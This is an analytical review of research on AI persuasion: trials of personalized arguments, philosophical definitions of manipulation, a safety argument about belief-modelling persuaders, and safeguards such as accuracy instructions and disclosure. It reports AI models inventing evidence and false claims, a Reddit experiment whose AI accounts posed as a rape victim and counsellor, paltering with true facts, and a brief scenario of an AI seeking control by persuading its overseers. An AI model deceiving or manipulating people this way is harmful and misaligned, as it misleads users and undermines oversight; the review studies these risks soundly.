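The size of the effect doesn't show whether knowing a person's beliefs helps, either. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants who initially disagreed with the persuader shifted by an average of 15.2 points. Participants in the conspiracy experiments, who all initially disagreed with the AI, shifted by about the same amount. The comparison is rough because conspiracy theories and British policy are very different subjects, but it suggests that a persuader doesn't need to know people's reasons in advance to have an effect this large.

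A follow-up with 1,297 participants, *Just the facts*, varied the conversation in eight ways. The effect persisted when the AI announced that it wanted to change people's minds, when it was concise, and when it gave information without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI had to argue without presenting any counterevidence. The researchers conclude that the conversations work by giving people facts that address their specific reasons. The experiment is good evidence that the facts matter, but it is harder to judge from it whether tailoring them to each person matters. Testing that would require giving some people equally good facts that address someone else's reasons.

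*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment run after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. People who discussed the event with a language model believed conspiracy theories about it less than a control group did, by 0.38 standard deviations. Some of the control group had read a static fact sheet about the event, and the others had chatted about something irrelevant. A conversation differs from a fact sheet in many ways besides tailoring, including how long it holds people's attention and how many facts it can cover, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of tailoring.

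### Personalization trials of 2026

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested whether appealing to people's values makes a persuader more effective when it is already answering their claims. They recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US presidential election. In both main conditions, an AI checked the specific claim each participant made. In one, its response focused on information, and in the other, it tailored its response to the participant's values. Both conversations reduced participants' confidence in their claims more than an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and the effects of the two conversations did not differ significantly.

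This result fits with the poor performance of moral reframing in the British trials. It suggests that once an AI has answered someone's stated reason, knowing their values adds little to its persuasiveness, at least on a factual question such as whether an election was fair. It doesn't show that tailoring fails, since both versions responded to what the person had said.

Values seem to matter more when the question is what someone should want. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The researchers chose stocks for which several rankings were defensible, and assigned the AI a ranking to promote before it knew the participant's choice. For half of the participants, the AI framed its arguments around their demographics and values. This framing did not change the recommendation,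 the evidence or the order of the arguments.

The share of people who reconsidered their ranking was 35.0% without this framing and 59.2% with it. With 120 people in each group, the uncertainty on this difference of 24 percentage points is about 12 points either way, so the estimate is imprecise but the effect is very unlikely to be zero. Matching the AI's communication style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings. People who got the tailored arguments noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or more often correct.

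This is the strongest recent evidence for tailoring, and the effect is much larger than 0.43 points. The outcomes are hard to compare, since changing how one ranks three stocks may take only a slight change of opinion. But personal knowledge should also be more valuable in this task, because someone's circumstances and values are good reasons to prefer one investment to another and have less bearing on whether a policy would work. The researchers also held the evidence constant, so the untailored AI couldn't make up for lacking personal information by producing more facts.

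Tailoring can also make arguments less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and experts' advice to set aside a budget for its risks. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. For some participants, it explained each point with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, which it mentioned openly. The most persuasive version was neutral in tone and made no reference to the person. Adding either the analogies or a warm tone made the assistant less persuasive, but adding both reduced its persuasiveness by less than the two separate reductions combined.

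A person's hobby gives them no reason to approve or reject a flood budget, and an explanation of water sensors in terms of baking may be harder to follow than a plain one. Together with the stock experiment, this suggests that personal information helps persuasion when it is relevant to the decision and may hurt it otherwise. But two experiments are weak evidence for that rule, and neither was designed to test it.

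Yazan and colleagues also describe political experiments by Lin and colleagues that show how easily one can overestimate the effect of personalization. In the first three, the chatbot personalized its answers for everyone, and an analysis after the fact identified personalization as its most effective strategy. The fourth experiment included a group without personalized answers and found no significant difference between the groups.

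All these trials involve a single conversation, but a persuader might benefit more from knowledge it builds up over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. The model either remembered the earlier conversations, had a summary of a long survey about the person, or had neither. Repeated use changed how competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, more than personalization did, though personalization did affect how people shared information and sought advice. The study did not measure persuasion, so it can't show whether remembering earlier conversations would make a model more persuasive.

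### What a conversation already reveals

In the British trials, the persuader without advance knowledge soon learned about the participant from the conversation. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, and participants had just written down their reasons, so they had them ready to mention. If a participant replies to the first message with "Meat-free food costs too much", the persuader learns only one turn later what it could have learned from a questionnaire. The trials therefore measured only the extra value of advance knowledge.

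Trials that compare persuaders with and without a profile of the person can understate the value of knowing that person's beliefs, because a persuader without a profile can learn them during the conversation. Suppose that knowing a person's main objection makes each message half a point more effective. Over seven messages, a persuader with a profile gains 3.5 points from this knowledge. A persuader without one learns the objection from the first reply and gains 3.0 points over the remaining six messages. The trial would show that personalization adds half a point, although knowing the objection was worth 3.5.

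The same half-point benefit would appear if the profile helped slightly and the persuader learned nothing from the conversation. A small benefit from advance knowledge therefore does not show whether opponent modelling is quite valuable or almost worthless.

In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Responding to the person's beliefs may account for all of the difference or none of it, because a nine-minute conversation also contains more arguments than a 200-word message and demands more attention.

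The slowed-down AI in the 2026 trials wrote about 55 words per message for an average of 6.4 turns, or roughly 350 words in all. Its effect was close to 10 points, about the same as that of the coached debaters. The fixed messages in the earlier trials had an effect of about 7 points. So a conversation may be more persuasive than a fixed message even when it contains little more text. But the two sets of trials used different issues and models, and a person who types replies is probably thinking harder than one who only reads.

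Some evidence also suggests that responding to a person's beliefs is not the main reason conversation persuades. In the British trials, instructions to draw out and use those beliefs made the persuader less effective. When o3 played MindGames with people, it often succeeded even though its disclosures rarely fitted what the target knew and valued.

An AI that writes quickly may also learn less about the person it is trying to persuade. The 2026 study suggests that long, rapid messages may have left participants less opportunity to evaluate the AI's claims and argue back. Objections are the most useful information a target can give an opponent model. Someone who answers a claim about heart disease with "My last check-up was fine" shows the persuader where its argument fails. If the persuader makes a dozen claims at once, the person may respond to only one or just write "Interesting", and the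 persuader can't tell which claims they accepted.

This remains a suggestion, because the researchers did not show that people counterargued less. People sent about as many replies to the fast AI (6.5 per conversation) as to the slow one (6.4), so they didn't just stop replying. If their replies did contain fewer objections, the persuader's most effective method would be depriving it of information it needs to model the person.

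### The comparison that would isolate belief tracking

To measure how much belief tracking adds to persuasion, a trial would have to give both groups a real conversation with the same model, keep the number of claims and the length of messages the same, and vary only how well the arguments fit each person's beliefs.

Researchers could test whether knowing a person's beliefs makes arguments more persuasive by swapping notes between participants. In one group, the persuader would choose its arguments using notes about the person it is talking to, and in the other, using notes about someone else who gave the same initial rating. For example, two people might oppose a new tax equally, one because of its cost and the other because it seems unfair. The persuader must not also use the conversation itself to choose its arguments, because it would soon correct for the wrong notes.

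A second version would test whether updating the notes helps. A program would revise them after every reply in one group, and leave them unchanged after the first reply in the other. The persuader would need to acknowledge what people say in both groups, because otherwise the trial would partly measure how people react to being ignored.

None of the large trials above makes either comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the information the persuader had beforehand but did not limit what it could learn during the conversation. The conspiracy studies gave the AI each believer's own reasons and compared the resulting conversations with conversations or texts that differed in other ways too. Hopkins and colleagues compared two tailored conversations with each other.

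The closest comparison with people is the much older tuition-fee trial by Hadoux and colleagues, in which choosing arguments using a model of the user's beliefs and concerns made almost no difference. But the trial had only 245 participants, so it could have missed a useful effect.

A modern version would be expensive but feasible. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a difference of one percentage point would take about 9,800 people in each of two groups, and the 2025 trials had almost four times that total number of participants.

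## When adapting to a person's beliefs becomes manipulation

Knowing about a person in advance may add little to a persuader's average effect, but how the persuader uses that knowledge still matters. A persuader could use the same knowledge to address the person's real worry or to exploit their fears.

Writers disagree about whether "persuasion" includes manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as a different thing that works by deception. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, uses "persuasion" for both and calls the honest kind "rational persuasion". The broader usage suits experiments better, because a model instructed to change someone's opinion may give honest reasons and deceive in the same message.

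### What counts as manipulation

Most people would call it manipulative to guilt-trip someone, nag them or make them doubt their own judgement. Philosophers have found it hard to say what these tactics have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, reviews the main attempts and finds problems with all of them.

One view is that manipulation bypasses reason, as a subliminal message would if it could make people buy a drink without thinking. But hardly any real tactic works like this. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has usually thought about it. Widening the definition to cover every influence that isn't a rational argument makes it far too broad, since it then includes dressing up for a job interview. Some philosophers therefore hold that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse without bypassing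 it. Moti Gorin defines it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. This leaves open which reasons count, since what would be good for someone may differ from what they care about.

Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulators either deceive people or play on a supposed weakness. This covers nagging, which works on people who can't bear much of it. However, his proposal doesn't explain why deception and playing on a weakness, which are quite different, are both manipulation.

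Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation can be fully visible. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another, a marketing expert who doesn't plan to have children sees more and more baby adverts as she approaches thirty. She knows how the targeting works, yet she begins to doubt her decision.

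Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on the target's alertness. On this view, a salesman who appeals to a car buyer's pride has not manipulated him if the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman would have treated a less observant customer the same way. The view also encourages governments to train the public to spot tricks when they could be regulating the people who use them. Influence can also go unnoticed without being manipulative, as when a patient doesn't notice what a nurse does during an operation.

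Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to do so. The test is whether the manipulator would have used the same method if it had shown no reasons. This definition is broader than indifference to truth, since a person can choose a true statement purely because it works. Klenk does not think manipulation is always wrong, and suspects that it is often acceptable with young children.

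Others have given up on a strict definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen lists features that make influence more manipulative, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and departing from what people expect in the situation. He also lists getting into the target's head, which is what an opponent model is for. On his view, this would count towards calling a persuader manipulative but would not be enough on its own.

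### Four persuaders

Four cases show where these accounts disagree.

- A doctor asks why a patient refuses blood-pressure tablets. He says that similar tablets made his father dizzy and caused a fall. She explains that he would start on a low dose, and what to do if he feels faint.
- Someone tells an AI that the moon landings were fake because the flag seems to wave. The AI explains that a horizontal rod held the flag out.
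- A car seller knows that a buyer wants low running costs. She truthfully tells him that the car uses little fuel, and leaves out that repairs are expensive.
- A companion app infers from a man's late-night messages that he is lonely. When he tries to cancel, it asks who he will talk to now, because messages like this have stopped other people from cancelling.

| What would make the influence manipulative | Doctor | Debunker | Seller | Companion app |
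|---|---|---|---|---|
| It bypasses the target's reasoning | No | No | No | Not entirely |
| It deceives or exploits a weakness | No | No | Arguably, by deceiving | Yes |
| The target can't easily notice it | No | No, if the AI's aim is clear | Yes, as to the repairs | Partly |
| The persuader doesn't care whether it reveals reasons | No | Depends on why the AI chose that fact | Not necessarily | Yes |

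The doctor isn't manipulating the patient, because dizziness bears on whether the patient should take the tablets. But she could still misuse what she knows. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. A doctor has to present the figures somehow, and defenders of such "nudges" argue that an unavoidable choice can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview. An opponent model makes the problem worse, since a doctor who knows which wording will sway a particular patient can no longer claim that she had to pick one at random.

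The debunker shows that adapting to someone's beliefs doesn't have to rely on concealment. In a later experiment on conspiracy theories, the AI remained effective when it told people it wanted to change their minds. Klenk's definition is harder to apply, because it depends on what the AI would have said if the facts had been different. An AI that would have invented a detail about the flag as readily as it stated a true one is careless, even if everything it says in the conversation is true. A manipulative persuader and an honest one could therefore produce identical transcripts.

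The seller is the most difficult case, and the closest to what researchers have trained and tested. A persuader in MindGames wins by disclosing two facts that help its case and withholding two that hurt it. Every statement is true, and the target reasons correctly from what it knows. Klenk's definition may not count the seller as manipulative, because the only test is whether her method reveals reasons to buy the car. She could mention only genuine reasons to buy while concealing a stronger reason not to. Gorin's account handles this better, because a description of running costs that deliberately omits repairs doesn't track the buyer's reasons.

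Few people would call an advertiser manipulative just for leaving out a drawback. Buyers know that a seller wants the sale, and they can ask about repairs or read a review. A doctor who left out a serious side effect would be using the same method but doing something much worse, because her patient relies on her for impartial advice. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which explains the difference well. When someone asks a general-purpose chatbot for advice, its role is closer to the doctor's than to the seller's. If its operator has told it to favour a product, it can mislead the user without saying anything false.

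The companion app is manipulative on most accounts. The problem is that it would send the message whether or not staying was good for the man. Inferring that he was lonely wasn't manipulative in itself, since the app could have used the same inference to suggest a local choir, or asked him whether he was lonely and let him correct the guess. His loneliness might even be a good reason to keep the app.

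### When a model of someone's beliefs makes an argument more respectful

A doctor who reads the same leaflet to every patient doesn't manipulate them, but she doesn't take them very seriously. The man whose father fell has to listen to answers to questions he never had. If she finds out what he believes, she can make her argument more relevant and treat his objection as one that deserves an answer.

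It also lets her find out whether he is right. If he already has dizzy spells, she may prescribe something else. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". One sign that a persuader treats reasons as justifiers is that the persuader's own view can change. ToMAP models the target's objections, but its instructions forbid it to switch positions even if an objection is correct. That rule is normal in a debating exercise but a poor design for a system that gives advice.

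Tailoring an explanation helps only if the model of the listener is accurate. If the doctor assumes from the patient's clothes that he is worried about cost, her tailored explanation will be less useful than the leaflet, and probably more insulting.

Refusing to influence people can also do harm. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as an excess in how, and how much, someone tries to influence others. The opposite fault is influencing them too little, for example by withholding helpful advice or letting a drunk guest drive home. A chatbot that avoided every disagreement so as not to manipulate its users would have this second fault.

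Some philosophers set a stricter standard for tailoring. Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion rule out reasons the persuader doesn't accept and emotions the persuader doesn't share. An atheist could not use scripture to win over a believer, even if the believer found the argument relevant and sound. An animal-rights campaigner could tell her neighbour about the price of lentils only if she herself thought saving money was a reason to eat them. It isn't clear how to apply these conditions to a language model, which can argue either side of almost anything.

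Manipulation can be objectionable even when it has a good result. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. Most people would forgive the friend, but an honest approach would have been better. Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the presumption against it. Cohen disagrees because he counts many harmless kindnesses as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier.

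### Manipulation without a manipulator's intentions

Many definitions of manipulation mention what the manipulator wants, and it is doubtful that a program wants anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different versions of a website and keeps whatever increases some behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. The algorithm could settle on methods that would clearly be manipulative if a person had chosen them. A language model trained with reinforcement learning to change people's attitudes closely fits this description.

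Philosophers have suggested dropping the requirement of intent for such programs, keeping it and concluding that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone, or saying that it manipulates in a looser sense. Klenk's account is more practical, because a program can lack any concern for revealing reasons without having intentions like a person's. A related approach is to ask whether the designers took enough care to prevent manipulative methods. Han and colleagues told their persuader not to use unverified information, but its reward didn't enforce this. A developer who saw a persuader inventing evidence and released it unchanged would be much more open to blame, even if both programs produced the same conversation.

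### The safety argument

The case for treating opponent modelling as a danger has five premises:

1. A persuader that models beliefs is more persuasive.
2. It is cheap to build.
3. The target can't see the model or how the persuader uses it.
4. A reward for changing attitudes is indifferent to whether the arguments are true.
5. One system can talk to a very large number of people.

If all five premises hold, whoever controls such a system could move many people towards a belief for bad reasons, without those people understanding how. Some of the premises are better supported than others.

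Most evidence that belief modelling increases persuasive power comes from simulated targets. In the largest trials with people, knowing about the person in advance added less than half a point out of 100, though personal values made a much larger difference in the experiment on pharmaceutical stocks. The premise is therefore plausible for some decisions but weak as a general rule. The argument can be made without this premise, since AI models out-persuaded trained debaters without an explicit opponent model, but it would then be about persuasive AI in general.

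Computing resources are a smaller obstacle, since ToMAP took about a day to train on five workstation graphics cards, and its code is public. Han and colleagues also applied the method to another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, with better results. The model's average agreement shift against three simulated targets rose from 12.4 points to 24.4, compared with 17.3 for the best of the much larger untrained models. However, reinforcement learning without any belief modelling raised it to 21.8, so most of the gain came from practice against a target.

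Nobody has shown that these small models persuade people, and a political campaign could instead prompt a leading commercial model. The small models are more worrying when used by someone a commercial developer would refuse or investigate, because they can run on a private computer.

### Signals that people don't choose to give

People usually can't see the opponent model a system has built of them. Human persuaders also keep their impressions to themselves, but a customer knows roughly what a salesman can see and can keep a straight face. If a system tracked the customer's pupils, the reaction would be much harder to hide.

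*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 24 people who talked to a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes, in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held. In two of these, the model received readings of the person's heart rate and pupil size after every reply, with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. The headset looked and felt the same in all four conversations. Participants learned about the sensing only after their second conversation.

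Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. Across all four conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

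The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's feelings correctly. The version with sensing had both the readings and an instruction to adapt, and the version without it had neither. In an earlier check, judges recognised emotional adaptation in almost all replies when the model had both, in 15% when it had only the instruction, and in 3% when it had only the readings. So the readings changed what the model wrote, but random readings might have changed it just as much, since ToMAP did nearly as well with random estimates of agreement. To test whether accuracy mattered, the researchers would have to give the model readings from a different person.

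The chatbot also asked questions less often when sensing was on. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% when sensing was off. It may have been more persuasive simply because it made more statements, rather than because it adapted to the person's pupils.

Disclosure seems to have changed how persuasive participants found the chatbot more than how far it shifted their attitudes. After participants learned about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33 and was no longer statistically significant. Attitude shifts showed no corresponding fall. But the disclosure always came halfway through, so participants may also have been getting tired or used to the chatbot. The sample of 24 was also too small to rule out a moderate effect on attitudes. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but said, "I couldn't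 really tell what it was doing with it." A notice that the headset measures pupils would not have explained how the chatbot used the measurements.

Noticing the influence might not protect people anyway, as Klenk's marketing expert illustrates. In the stock experiment, participants noticed the tailoring and still changed their rankings more often. There is also some evidence that people are easier to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed a person had written them. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their views more. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI had no real opinion or had a fixed one, which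 would make arguing with it pointless. The topics were trivial, though, and people may argue back more about abortion or immigration.

### Truth, scale and the Reddit experiment

Rewarding a persuader for attitude change comes close to building in the carelessness Klenk describes. The training favours whichever sentence raises the target's agreement, whether or not it reveals a reason to agree. In the Old Bailey experiments, this led prosecutors to fabricate evidence.

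A persuader that is indifferent to truth won't necessarily lie. If true arguments worked best, a persuader trained on people's reactions would learn to use them. In the British trials, false claims did not seem to persuade people any better than true ones, although accuracy still fell when the models tried to supply more facts. Developers can also reward accuracy, which would deter invented evidence but would not stop a persuader from telling only the convenient part of the truth, as the car seller does.

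Manipulation can be harder to expose when a chatbot does it in many private conversations. If a candidate promises lower taxes in one town and more spending in the next, a journalist can report both speeches. A chatbot could tell each voter different true facts and leave out the rest, and no voter would know what the others had heard.

In a 2025 experiment, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The program inferred personal attributes of people who had posted there and tailored its replies to them. These people believed they were talking to other users. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

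*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts used GPT-4o and changed people's minds at a rate in the 98th percentile of the forum's users. They also invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Those replies were manipulative by nearly any definition, because readers have good reason to give weight to a victim's testimony, and this testimony was made up.

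The result is weak evidence about opponent modelling itself, because tailoring, the false identities and GPT-4o's general skill could all have contributed to the percentile. In an earlier test by OpenAI, contractors who rated GPT-4o's arguments on similar topics put it at about the 78th percentile. Linch treats the gap as evidence that laboratory tests underestimate persuasive ability, but the two tests also measured different things, since a reader can rate an argument highly without changing their mind.

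It is also unclear whether hiding the AI made it more persuasive. Tomaino's results suggest that accounts openly run by AI might have met less resistance. The deception mattered because it gave people no chance to decline a conversation with a machine.

### Evidence outside experiments

ChangeMyView is a real forum, but an unusually receptive one, because people go there to ask for arguments against their views. The sceptics' main objection to the safety argument is that most people don't ask for such arguments, and that an AI can't persuade anyone who isn't listening.

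Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have agreed to read long messages and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Persuading voters by text is harder. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, and 1.7% of them replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more. Even if the chatbot had moved everyone who replied by ten points out of 100, roughly the effect in experiments, the average shift across everyone it texted would have been 0.17 points.

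Simon also thinks persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention, which is the bottleneck. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs between $48 and $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign, but much smaller than the low cost of generating text might suggest.

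Tadepalli also looks for large effects and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. Polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

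This is good evidence against the idea that AI persuasion already decides elections, but weaker evidence against smaller effects. A shift of half a point wouldn't be visible in a national result because too many other things influence the vote. Most of the money went on adverts, which can't adapt to anyone's objections. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, and the operations it describes used weaker models than those available now. A successful covert operation would also be less likely to appear in such a report.

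The difficulty of getting people's attention mainly limits persuaders that approach strangers. A man who opens a companion app every night to talk about his day has already given it his attention, along with plenty of material for modelling what he believes and fears. Premises about cost and reach hardly matter in his case.

In the eight-week trial, an assistant with hidden political instructions had very little effect, which is reassuring on this point. However, the assistant argued about policy and did not try to build a relationship. Nobody has run a comparable test of an app that uses information about a lonely person to keep them subscribed.

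Part of the disagreement is about what persuasion includes. Tadepalli limits the question to political and social-media messages. Linch includes building relationships, capturing attention and deception, and still places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects than to the experiments, and points out that the charity donations in the best-known trial were fractions of a pound.

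Linch is nevertheless much more worried than the sceptics about future systems. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) argues that AI could soon exceed the best human manipulators, and that this ability would be important in many of the most likely ways for AI to take over. The sceptics' evidence can't rule that out, because it covers only how people respond to today's systems. An AI seeking control might need to persuade only a few people who already work with it every day, rather than millions of uninterested voters, and counts of unanswered text messages are almost no evidence of how those few people would respond.

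## Safeguards and rules for models that adapt to beliefs

Safeguards for a language model that adapts its persuasion to people's beliefs can govern what the model says, what people are told about it, what it infers about them, or who can use it. Most experiments with human participants test rules about accuracy and disclosure. A model that has inferred someone's beliefs can follow these rules and still mislead them by being selective about which facts it mentions.

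### Requiring accuracy

In 2026, Costello and colleagues tested whether language models promote conspiracy theories as effectively as they debunk them. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. The models were allowed to lie, except in the third experiment, where their instructions required accurate and truthful arguments. The last three rows of the table come from the fourth experiment, which divided 1,272 people among four newer models.

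| Model | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed (1,092 people) | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o (814 people) | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate (818 people) | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
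| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o promoted the theories about as effectively as it debunked them, although a fact-checking program classed 91% of the theories as false. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Participants rated the promoter's arguments as stronger than the debunker's and said the promoter gave them more new information. However, debunking produced large shifts in belief more often in the first experiment, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion.

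The accuracy instruction cut the promoter's effect from 11.9 points to 4.6 and left the debunker's roughly the same. In about 15% of the promoting conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, often because the accurate information it presented was evidence against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of what it had been without the instruction. Weaker arguments therefore account for about four points of the drop, and the conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory account for about three.

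Those remaining 7.6 points show the limits of the instruction. In the second experiment, the quarter of promoting conversations whose claims were most accurate still raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average promoting conversation. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", or using true statements to mislead, for example by presenting a suggestive fact without its context.

A fact-checker who examines one statement at a time can't detect paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. A winning persuader in MindGames could pass a check on every message while withholding the facts that hurt its case. Knowing what the target believes makes paltering easier, because the persuader can work out which omissions the target won't notice. Costello and colleagues did not vary what the model knew about each person, so their experiments can't show how much an opponent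 model would add to its persuasiveness.

Correcting people afterwards also worked. In the first experiment, a second conversation rebutted the promoter's false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below where it had started. But an accurate but one-sided conversation would contain few false claims to rebut, so the correction would have to supply what the persuader left out, and someone would need to know what that was.

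GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, mostly refused to mislead people even though it had permission to lie. It tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to. More often it argued against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.0 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions. However, GPT-5.2 may have resisted because the theories were recognisably false. It might not resist when told to argue for a new tax or a particular car, since it would not have to defend a false conclusion and could persuade people by choosing which true facts to present.

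### Disclosing the persuader's purpose

Han and colleagues recommend telling users of systems like ToMAP when an AI is persuading them and letting them opt out. The evidence suggests that the notice has to mention persuasion, because telling people only that they are dealing with an AI does very little.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy. Some saw a label attributing it to an AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were, although about 95% of the people who saw a label believed it.

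In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, another saw a label stating that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions. The instructions were to persuade the user of a stated position with facts and evidence, and to hide that goal.

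| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. People who read the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought less of the campaign behind it, so campaigns have a reason to avoid such notices unless the law requires them.

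In the *Just the facts* experiments on conspiracy theories, by contrast, the AI remained effective after telling people it wanted to change their minds. The British notice also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, and people may have reacted more to this than to the goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the notice only as a whole, so they can't tell which part people reacted to. They also warn that its effect may weaken once people have seen many such notices.

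Halving persuasion isn't always an improvement. The notice gave people a reason to be suspicious of the chatbot, but no way of telling which of its arguments were misleading. The notice was estimated to reduce persuasion on all 60 issues in the experiment, so people presumably discounted some good arguments too.

Neither experiment told people whether the AI was modelling their beliefs. A notice could read, "This assistant estimates which objections you hold and chooses its arguments to fit." The EU already has a similar rule for political adverts. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, Regulation 2024/900 requires advertisers who target people using personal data to disclose the main criteria and logic of the targeting, but it doesn't cover chatbots. Judging by the virtual-reality experiment, a notice about belief modelling might need to explain each use as it happens.

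There is less evidence on opting out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to stay for two rounds, and people who had read the instructions then wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice (3.4 versus 3.0). Someone who received the same notice from a real campaign could close the window. Opting out of belief modelling while continuing to talk is harder, because even a persuader with no stored profile can learn a person's objections from their replies.

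### Showing people what the model has inferred

Showing people the opponent model would let them correct it. In the user study for *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), participants could see and adjust the chatbot's internal representation of them. Some were surprised that it existed. Seven felt that the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, and five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot infer their demographic details. One said that if such a model was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". These reactions support giving people access, but they don't show that access makes anyone harder to persuade.

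Demographic details are also the least informative part of an opponent model. A display for a persuader like ToMAP could instead list the predicted objections and the target's estimated agreement with each. This might help the target, since ToMAP's estimates are often wrong. The display could also show the target which arguments the persuader had considered and rejected.

This works only if the program has a readable opponent model and its operator is honest. Cheng and You's persuader never writes one down. A dishonest operator could display a harmless profile and use another, or use every correction to learn something the persuader would otherwise have had to ask.

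Limiting a model's memory would remove what it learned in earlier conversations. This would probably do little to weaken a political persuader, since advance information added little to persuasion in the British trials. Limits might matter more for a companion app that stores what a user confides over months, but trials haven't tested this.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to object to profiling for direct marketing, and special protection for data about their political opinions. These protections are easier to use against a stored profile than against an estimate that exists only during a conversation and that the person never sees.

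### Testing for manipulation before release

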